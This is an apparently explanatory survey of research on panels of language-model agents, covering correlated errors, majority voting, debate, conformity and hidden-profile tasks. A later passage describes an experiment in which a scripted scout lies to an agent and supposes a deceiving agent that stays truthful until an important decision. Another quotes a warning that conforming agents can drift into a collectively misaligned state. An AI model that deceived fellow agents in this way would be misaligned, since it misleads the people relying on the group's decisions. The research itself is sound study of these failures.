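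Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, keep the theorem's assumption that advisers vote independently and calculate how often a user would see them disagree. They define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but there is visible dissent in about 61%. Both probabilities approach 100% as the number of advisers grows. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers.

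A divided panel may therefore be working as Condorcet's theorem predicts, and rare disagreement is some reason to suspect shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a panel splits with how often an independent panel of the same accuracy would. They caution that easy questions also reduce dissent, so a shortfall in splits points to shared errors only if it remains after allowing for question difficulty and unequal accuracy.

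### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement, covering more than 350 models. It compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% at random.

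The correlation ρ measures whether two models fail on the same questions, while this agreement rate measures whether they then give the same wrong answer. Both affect the outcome of a vote. If ten models fail together, three others that answer correctly can still win when the ten scatter over nine wrong answers, but will lose when the ten all choose the same one.

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company and between models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these factors. This may be because good models already answer correctly the questions on which they would have erred independently, so their remaining errors are mostly on deceptive questions. Whatever the reason, replacing a panel's members with better models will probably make each member more accurate but the panel less independent.

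*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these cases, but even then a user could not check the models' shared answer by adding another model.

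Newer models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper's conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer goes too far, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

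### Panels compared with their best members

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of statements from each of three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 human annotators on each item. Kohli also simulated how the panel would have scored if each judge had kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. In a fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses, and each item had a fixed correct answer.

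| Task | Panel's score | Best judge's score | Simulated score with independent errors | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 0.44 | 2.0 |

The first three tasks are scored against human opinion, so an "error" there means a disagreement with most annotators. Where annotators disagreed with each other, nine models that shared an unpopular but defensible reading would appear to share a mistake. Kohli's other results weaken this objection but don't remove it. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7. The effective number was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on the annotators.

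All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable than split ones for this panel, unlike in the one-question-in-ten example. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

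Mixing model families did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors, which averaged about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46, and the panel's score fell to 69.2%.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a demanding test, because the user has to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel still gained about 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Voting is reasonable for someone who has several models and no record of their accuracy, but hard to defend once such a record exists.

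Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested many more combinations, using 30 models on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. A majority vote beat the best member in 9.98% of the 4,060 possible groups of three. Because users may not know the best member in advance, Kim also picked it by its score on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 18.71% of groups. After adjusting for the members' accuracy, Kim found that groups with more shared errors gained less from voting, although the association was modest.

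Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the researchers ignored the shared errors.

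*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines split votes among three agents built on models from different companies, which answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds of discussion, the agents split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, about one in four. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect referee who sided with the dissenter in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

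He and colleagues attribute the lost answers to shared errors, but the one-in-four figure is weak evidence for that. When three independent voters, each right 75% of the time, split two to one on a yes-or-no question, the dissenter is also right exactly one time in four. The low rate of disagreement is better evidence. Independent voters of that accuracy would split on 56% of questions, but these agents split on 39%. Easy questions may explain part of the difference, and discussion probably explains some too, since agents that see one another's answers tend to converge.

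### Low variety in behaviour

Agents can also make similar choices on tasks with no fixed list of answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could name its own branch (a separate line of work on a project's code), and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group of agents each to create something impressive, over half decided to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

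Eighteen of the 30 agents chose the same branch name from an almost unlimited set, without having agreed on it. This was not a shared error, since no branch name is wrong. If 18 of 30 people had chosen one name, an observer would assume that they had talked or that there was a strong reason for the choice. With 30 copies of one model in the same situation, it is more likely that the model tends to choose that name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models, but still less than people do.

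### Recovering some of the lost accuracy

Developers can change the panel's members, the rule that combines their answers, or both. A panel of different models is at least better than one made of copies of the same model. In Li and Hai's data, a majority vote among three samples of the same model produced almost no improvement, while models from different families made some independent errors that a vote could remove. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation among his nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the gap between the panel and a simulated version whose judges err independently. He doesn't know which models would reduce the correlation that much.

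Kohli is more pessimistic about the rule. He tried giving more weight to judges with better records and, separately, a standard statistical method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. Weighting the judges by their correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from judges equivalent to about 2.2. This doesn't follow from the formula, which describes an average with equal weights. Reversing unanimous verdicts in the one-question-in-ten example raises accuracy from 81% to 87% without changing the correlation. But his results suggest that such patterns are hard to exploit in practice when the rule uses only the votes.

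Selection is an alternative to counting. A judge, usually another model, reads the candidate answers and chooses one, so a good answer can win with a single supporter. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calculate how good the judge has to be. Let *M* be the average quality of a mixed team's answers, *O* the average quality of its best answer to each question, and *B* the quality of a strong model alone. If a judge's skill runs from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (always choosing the best answer), the mixed team beats the strong model when that skill exceeds

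(*B* − *M*) ÷ (*O* − *M*)

For example, if *M* is 60, *B* is 70 and *O* is 85, the judge must capture more than 40% of the available improvement.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested several ways of forming a team of models and combining its answers on 42 tasks, measuring how often the team's answer beat that of a single strong model. A team of different models won 81% of the time when a judge chose among its answers, about 50% with a majority vote, and 18% when a model blended the answers into one. A team of identical models with a judge won 51%, as one would expect if the judge had nothing to choose between. However, AI judges also decided which answer won, and when Maryanskyy and colleagues used judges that had not helped select the answers, the win rates shrank by 53–67%, though the order of the methods stayed much the same. Because these results measure what AI judges prefer, they are weaker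 evidence about truth than a test with known answers would be.

Tests with known answers also show some benefit from examining the agents' reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the agents' shared steps into a tree that branches where their reasoning diverges. An auditing model then compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported one, without treating the number of agents on a branch as evidence. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it could not simply learn to pick the more popular branch.

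Across four existing multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the auditor scored about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote on average. When the majority was wrong and a minority right, it chose the correct answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. A model that judged the complete answers did about as well as a majority vote overall, so the gain seems to come from examining the point of disagreement. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and mathematics suits this method because an auditor can check each step.

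He and colleagues also found that using an ordinary AI judge to decide whether to overturn the majority in two-to-one votes did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier worked better. Its inputs describe how the agents argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and whether it brought new arguments. Eight of the 22 inputs come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning, so the classifier is not wholly free of the errors that language models share. Its decisions to overturn a majority were right 81.2% of the time, and it improved the results on all six benchmarks. He and colleagues tuned it separately for each benchmark on questions with known answers, so anyone using it on a new kind of question will first need a set of cases with reliable answers.

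## Experiments on discussion: debate, persuasion and conformity

Unlike a vote, discussion can let an agent see why its answer is wrong and change it before the group decides. It can also let an agent with a wrong answer mislead the others. Most experiments on these effects use multi-agent debate, a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### The standard debate

A debate of this kind runs as follows:

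1. Each agent answers the question on its own and gives its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own response and those of the others.
3. Each agent writes a new response, in which it may keep its answer or change it.
4. After a fixed number of rounds of reading and revising, the system takes a majority vote of the latest answers.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) follows the wording of Du and colleagues' instructions, which ask each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine every solution, including its own. The agents have no sides to defend and may all end up with the same answer, unlike the debaters in the safety method called AI debate, who are opponents.

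In some versions every agent reads every other agent's response. In others each agent reads only a few, or a central agent collects the responses and writes an updated one. Debates also end in different ways. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems decide by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus, and that almost all set a maximum number of rounds.

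Tillmann's review, which covers work up to February 2025, concludes that groups of agents often do better than single agents at arithmetic, software development and summarising text. This doesn't show that discussion helps, because agents that debate also vote, and a vote among five agents often beats a single agent's answer even when the five don't discuss the question. To find out what discussion adds, researchers have to compare a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote on their last ones.

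### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison and also built a mathematical model to explain the result. In the model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and the agent gives the answer with that probability. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent (itself included) that gave that answer. If the right answer has weight α out of a total of *S*, and *c* of the *N* agents give the right answer, then

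new belief in the right answer = (α + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *N*)

Suppose five agents are diagnosing the shop's server, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the disk, which is at fault, and 2 on the update, so its belief in the disk is 60%. If all five happen to answer "disk", the belief rises to 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. If only one does, it falls to 40%. On average three do, which leaves it at 60%.

The same cancellation happens with any starting weights. If *p* is the belief α ÷ *S*, the expected number of right answers is *Np*, so the expected new belief is

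(*Sp* + *Np*) ÷ (*S* + *N*) = *p*

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may move the agents much closer to the right answer or much further from it, but these changes cancel out over many debates.

The theorem applies only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents in a ring that read only their neighbours may not, because after one round they have seen different answers. A mixture of strong and weak agents may not meet it either, although Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale in some of these cases.

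A much bigger assumption is that agents update their beliefs by counting answers and ignoring reasons, so a wrong answer with a poor argument has as much influence as a right answer with a proof. If right answers came with better reasons and therefore counted for one and a half each, three right answers out of five would raise the belief from 60% to 7.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 65%. The theorem covers agents that only count answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do more than that.

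Discussion can change how often the majority is right even when the agents' beliefs stay constant on average. In the server example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. The majority does worse because all five agents have now read the same five answers, so their votes are no longer independent.

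### Voting and debating compared

Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, using two small open-weight models. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when each agent could read every other agent's responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
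| Vote after three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting without discussion performed best with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, groups that debated for three or more rounds did worse than a single agent.

Most of voting's lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On randomly generated arithmetic problems, a vote among five Qwen agents was right 99% of the time without debate and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, which cover medicine, logic, common sense and similar subjects, two rounds of debate scored on average 1.3 points higher than voting with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama. So outside mathematics, discussion made little difference, as the martingale model predicts.

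The arithmetic results fit the model less well. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the problems, but the agents' average accuracy was 54% in the first debate round that Choi and colleagues list, and then stayed between 48% and 50%. Choi and colleagues present the steady accuracy across rounds as support for the theorem, but the theorem also predicts that accuracy would stay near 81%. One possible cause of the drop is the limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) on each response, which may have cut off agents that were working through several solutions. Accuracy on formal logic also fell, from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

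The way a program reads the agents' answers can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. With Du and colleagues' method of reading answers, Qwen agents scored 75.3% on school mathematics problems after a debate and 67.0% in a vote without one. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a standard form, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older program had marked some right answers wrong because it could not find them in the text. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect how neatly agents wrote their answers.

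The results were similar with more capable models. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting both scored about 94% on school mathematics. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points on each of four benchmarks. Debate did modestly better in medicine when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84.2% after two rounds compared with 82.4% for voting. But an agent that answers and then revises twice writes three responses, so a vote using the same number of responses could include about three times as many agents.

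Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. In one experiment, any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the score for voting. This rule needs an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. The result also exaggerates what better discussion could achieve, because an agent that guesses again in every round has several chances to hit on the right answer, which it must then keep. A practical version, in which agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, scored about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a vote without discussion.

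### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn and colleagues studied teams that mix strong and weak models. They built ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (strongest to weakest). Each team answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. The table shows six teams' majority-vote accuracy before and after two rounds of debate.

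| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

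Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of these changes are only a point or two, within the margin of error, but a 12-point fall exceeds it. After debate, the team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent was less accurate than a single Llama agent on all three benchmarks.

Across the debates, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. This could happen even if bad arguments were no more persuasive than good ones, provided most of the initial answers were right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and each agent has a 10% chance of changing its answer for any reason, then on average the group loses eight right answers and gains at most two.

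Wynn and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is often reasonable, because two competent colleagues who agree are more likely to be right than one who dissents. In a team of three, it also doesn't change the outcome of the final vote if the other two already agree on a wrong answer, since the dissenter would have lost anyway. Debate can lower the score only if agents abandon a right answer that had a majority, or if a three-way split ends in a wrong answer.

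But if the dissenter conforms, a two-to-one vote becomes unanimous even though nobody has learned anything new about the question. An engineer who sees only the final vote will be more confident than the evidence justifies. Recording the first answers as well as the last avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

The researchers tested whether agents conform because they prefer agreement to accuracy. They told the agents that each correct answer earned a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. This instruction did not significantly reduce the number of changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the number rose, so telling the agents to aim for accuracy did not make them better at recognising false arguments.

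Style may also matter. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent gave a true answer calmly while another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. An AI judge often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice.

All the models in these experiments are old as of October 2026, and most were small even at the time. The strongest team in Wynn and colleagues' study, three GPT agents, barely changed after discussion, so the large losses may not carry over to current models.

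### When one right member can win the group over

In an ideal discussion, a single agent with the right answer could always convince the others. Suppose that five agents each have a 40% chance of solving a problem, independently of one another. A majority will solve it 32% of the time, but at least one agent will solve it 92% of the time. Ideal discussion would therefore make the group nearly three times as accurate as a majority vote.

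Fortuna and Bertalanič call such tasks disjunctive, a term from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. A group succeeds at a disjunctive task whenever one member finds the solution and the group recognises it. Recognising it is easiest when the other members can check the decisive step themselves, for example by redoing a line of arithmetic, following a proof, running a program against its tests or looking up a quotation.

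On other questions, agents have nothing to check. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can say that one phrase sounds more natural, but it cannot prove it. Rough numerical estimates and forecasts have a similar problem, because other agents can check the multiplication but not the guesses that went into it.

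Fortuna and Bertalanič found, as expected, that discussion helped more with mathematics than with estimation. When teams of five agents could read one another's answers and revise their own twice, their accuracy rose from 34.1% to 61.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 31.3% to 39.7% on competition mathematics. On estimates such as how many of something exist in the world, revision changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

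However, team size made almost no difference. The gain on GSM8K was 26.5 points with one colleague and 26.6 with 29. If the gain came from right members persuading the others, larger groups should have gained more, because they were more likely to contain a member with the right answer. A better explanation is that most of the models had to answer before reasoning in the first round, so revision gave them their first chance to reason before answering. The two models that always reasoned first gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points on average across five benchmarks. A single agent with five times the usual token budget gained 12.4 points on GSM8K. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test agents that revised their answers without seeing anybody else's, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the discussion.

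Larger groups also did slightly worse. On GSM8K, teams of 30 scored about one point lower than teams of five after revision. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that agents are more likely to adopt a wrong intermediate result when several others repeat it.

Wynn and colleagues provide better evidence that a strong member can persuade weaker ones. They tested a team of one GPT agent and two Llama agents. On GSM8K, debate raised the team's score from 88.4% to 92.8%, close to the 93.2% that a GPT agent scored alone. On CommonsenseQA, where the agents had little to check, debate lowered the team's score from 66.2% to 64.4%, far below the 74.8% that a GPT agent scored alone.

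A team of one GPT agent and two Mistral agents lost 2.4 points on GSM8K. Mistral solved only 34% of these problems alone, and an agent that cannot do the arithmetic is unlikely to recognise when another agent has done it correctly. Choi and colleagues' arithmetic problems were very easy to check, yet debate lowered their agents' accuracy by 23 points. A checkable step therefore helps only if the other agents can check it and do. The group doesn't have to rely on persuasion where a calculator or a test program can do the checking.

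### Agreement on questions with no right answer

In most debates, following the majority is partly sensible because the majority is often right. To measure conformity separately, researchers need a question on which other agents' choices contain no information. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in Science Advances in 2026, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. The agents had no leader, no instruction to cooperate and no reward for agreeing, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. Some groups still reached a consensus in experiments with up to 1,000 agents.

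A standard model from statistical physics shows how this can happen. Let *m* be the lead of option A, meaning the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. An agent that sees the others' choices picks A with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*))

where β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose that the group is split 60 to 40, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5 and all the agents choose again, the expected lead is tanh(0.1), or about 0.1, and after further rounds the group drifts back to an even split. If β is 2, the expected lead is tanh(0.4), or about 0.38, and it keeps growing until about 98% of the agents agree. The dividing line is a β of 1.

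De Marzo and colleagues measured the majority's pull on individual agents, which they call the majority force. An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports that the strength of this force depends on the model's capabilities and the size of the group. Beyond a critical group size, which depends on the model, the agents do not coordinate. In groups of 50, some models reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while others never did. Some of the most capable models could coordinate in groups larger than people typically manage.

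The research began in 2024, so the models in these experiments are old and the critical sizes probably don't apply to current agents. The sizes may also differ between decisions. *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from City St George's, describes a separate study that used the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name. That study found that the size at which a group's behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the group is deciding.

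Neither option in De Marzo and colleagues' task was right, and a group that agreed on one could just as easily have agreed on the other, so the consensus was not evidence of anything outside the group. The result shows how much agreement conformity alone can produce. If 1,000 agents with the same tendency all blamed the update for the shop's failed server, their agreement might reflect only a small accidental lead among the first answers.

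The same conformity could do harm when one option is worse than the other. In ScienceAlert, De Marzo warns that agents that each behave as intended can settle into a collectively misaligned state "purely through conformity". AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* adds that a well-coordinated group can agree completely and still make the wrong decision. The two-option task could not test this directly because it had no wrong answer.

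### One lying scout among four

The agents in these studies gave wrong answers by mistake, but Anthropic tested what happens when one source of information lies. An agent, the listener, made ten to fifteen scored decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models. Each scout reported part of the truth, but one also lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what the honest scouts reported.

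Anthropic compared the listener with a policy that trusts every report and with an ideal policy that identifies the liar and ignores it. The useful measure is how much of the accuracy gap between these two policies a model closes. If trusting everyone gives 60% accuracy and the ideal policy 90%, for example, a model that scores 84% has closed four fifths of the gap. Newer models closed more of the gap than older ones. On the route-finding task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A real deceiver would probably be harder to catch than a scripted one, because it could tell the truth until an important decision came up.

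Making agents more suspicious would help them resist liars, but it would also make them worse at accepting a fact that only one member knows. Suppose three scouts report a clear road and a fourth reports that a bridge is down. The listener should ignore the fourth scout if it is lying but believe it if it is the only one that has reached the bridge, and the listener sees the same four reports in either case.

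If the listener believes such lone reports with probability *q*, it chooses correctly in a proportion *q* of the cases where the lone scout is honest, and 1 − *q* of the cases where it is lying. Lowering *q* from 0.7 to 0.2 raises its success with liars from 30% to 80%, but cuts its success with honest scouts from 70% to 20%. If the two cases are equally common, it is right half the time whatever *q* is.

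To do better, the listener has to distinguish the two cases. It can consider how reliable the scout has been, whether the scout could have seen something the others missed, and whether the report can be checked. Anthropic argues that people solve the problem with conditional trust, which institutions support. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no such institutions and no reputation to lose. The listener in the scout experiment had ten or more decisions in which to learn which scout was unreliable, but agents that meet to debate a single question have no such record. Unless they can check a claim directly, they have little basis for judging it except how many others agree.

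## Experiments on divided information and unequal expertise

In most debate experiments, all the agents have the same facts, so they can only help one another reason. Members of a real team often know different things, and sometimes one member knows much more than the rest. A good group would bring out facts that only one member has and follow a member with better grounds for its answer. Language agents have trouble with both, although the size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

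### The evacuation problem

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 to study how people pool information. Li and colleagues adapted it for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents lead a village in heavy rain and must evacuate it to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know seven facts:

- A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill (three facts).
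- Hotels in West City have supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and the school at North Hill is usable but lacks privacy (three facts).
- A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

Each agent also has a private fact:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
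| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

North Hill looks like the worst choice from the shared facts, with the poorest accommodation and one of its routes closed. But the facts about the river and the dam together show the bridge will flood, and those about the truck and the fire show the tunnel is blocked. The driveway to North Hill is the only route left. To rule out either of the other places, the group has to combine facts from two agents. None of these facts looks decisive alone, and Agent 1 might even find the river level reassuring.

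Li and colleagues do not tell the agents in a group that their facts differ. Before the discussion, no agent has good grounds for choosing North Hill, so no method of voting on their first answers is likely to select it. The researchers also give the same task to single agents that have all eleven facts, to distinguish poor reasoning from poor communication.

Human groups often fail in this way. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups across 65 studies talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and were far less likely to solve hidden profiles than groups with complete information. Part of the reason is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and a private one 30% of the time. The evacuation needs all four private facts,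 and even if each person has an 80% chance of mentioning theirs, all four come up only 41% of the time.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates for the rest. They kept the 57 candidates on which GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This filter guarantees that the tasks are solvable and that a lone agent with partial information will usually get them wrong, but it doesn't determine how well groups do after discussion.

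The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents chose correctly, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts. These figures count individual agents, not majority votes. Most tasks have three options, so the agents did slightly worse after discussion than random guessing. Discussion still helped most models, because the shared facts had misled them so badly that only 8% to 22% of agents were right beforehand.

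For comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 24 groups of four people, who worked on three of the tasks in a 15-minute group chat and earned money for correct answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but better at pooling the facts they had. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between people's first score and their full-information score, but less than a third of the same gap for GPT-4.1. The comparison used few groups and tasks and a model from 2025, so it is weak evidence about people and current agents in general.

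### Where the facts get lost

Li and colleagues next made every agent begin by stating everything it knew. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. These agents could reason well from one another's facts as long as somebody stated them. Merely instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was less effective, with accuracy reaching 46.7% on the three tasks that people had also tried. Longer discussions didn't help much either, since 20 rounds gave a lower score than 15.

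Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, repeated the HiddenBench discussions with two small models from 2024 and a newer one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The DeepSeek groups were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the same model when it had all the facts. A text search found that agents stated their private facts in full in only 1.7% of cases, though the true figure is probably higher because the search would have missed many paraphrases. Even so, reading the discussions did not help a fresh copy of the model. It chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, while a copy that saw only the question and the options did so 35.9% of the time.

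The instructions may cause some of this silence. Agents in both studies were told to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent with five facts has to leave something out, and it doesn't know which of its facts the others lack. Imel and colleagues also allowed only two rounds of messages and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The scores therefore come from short, unguided conversations, and agents with more room to write might do better.

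Larger groups did worse on the whole. GPT-4.1 groups were right 51.4% of the time with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. Li and colleagues conclude that the failure worsens with size, but the evidence is weak because they used different tasks for each size and only five tasks for each of the three largest. Larger groups also have a harder job, since each extra agent holds another private fact that the group needs. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, three agents will mention all their facts 51% of the time, and seven agents 21% of the time.

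Models can give a fact the wrong weight even after an agent has stated it. Imel and colleagues gave models a complete list of the facts from a discussion, with the names of the agents who had stated each one. The models gave extra weight to facts with more names beside them, although those facts had more names only because the researchers had given them to every agent. When the shared facts were misleading, deleting the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%.

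### Procedures that bring out private facts

Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure that neither forces agents to disclose everything nor tells them that their information differs. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, the results were:

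| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

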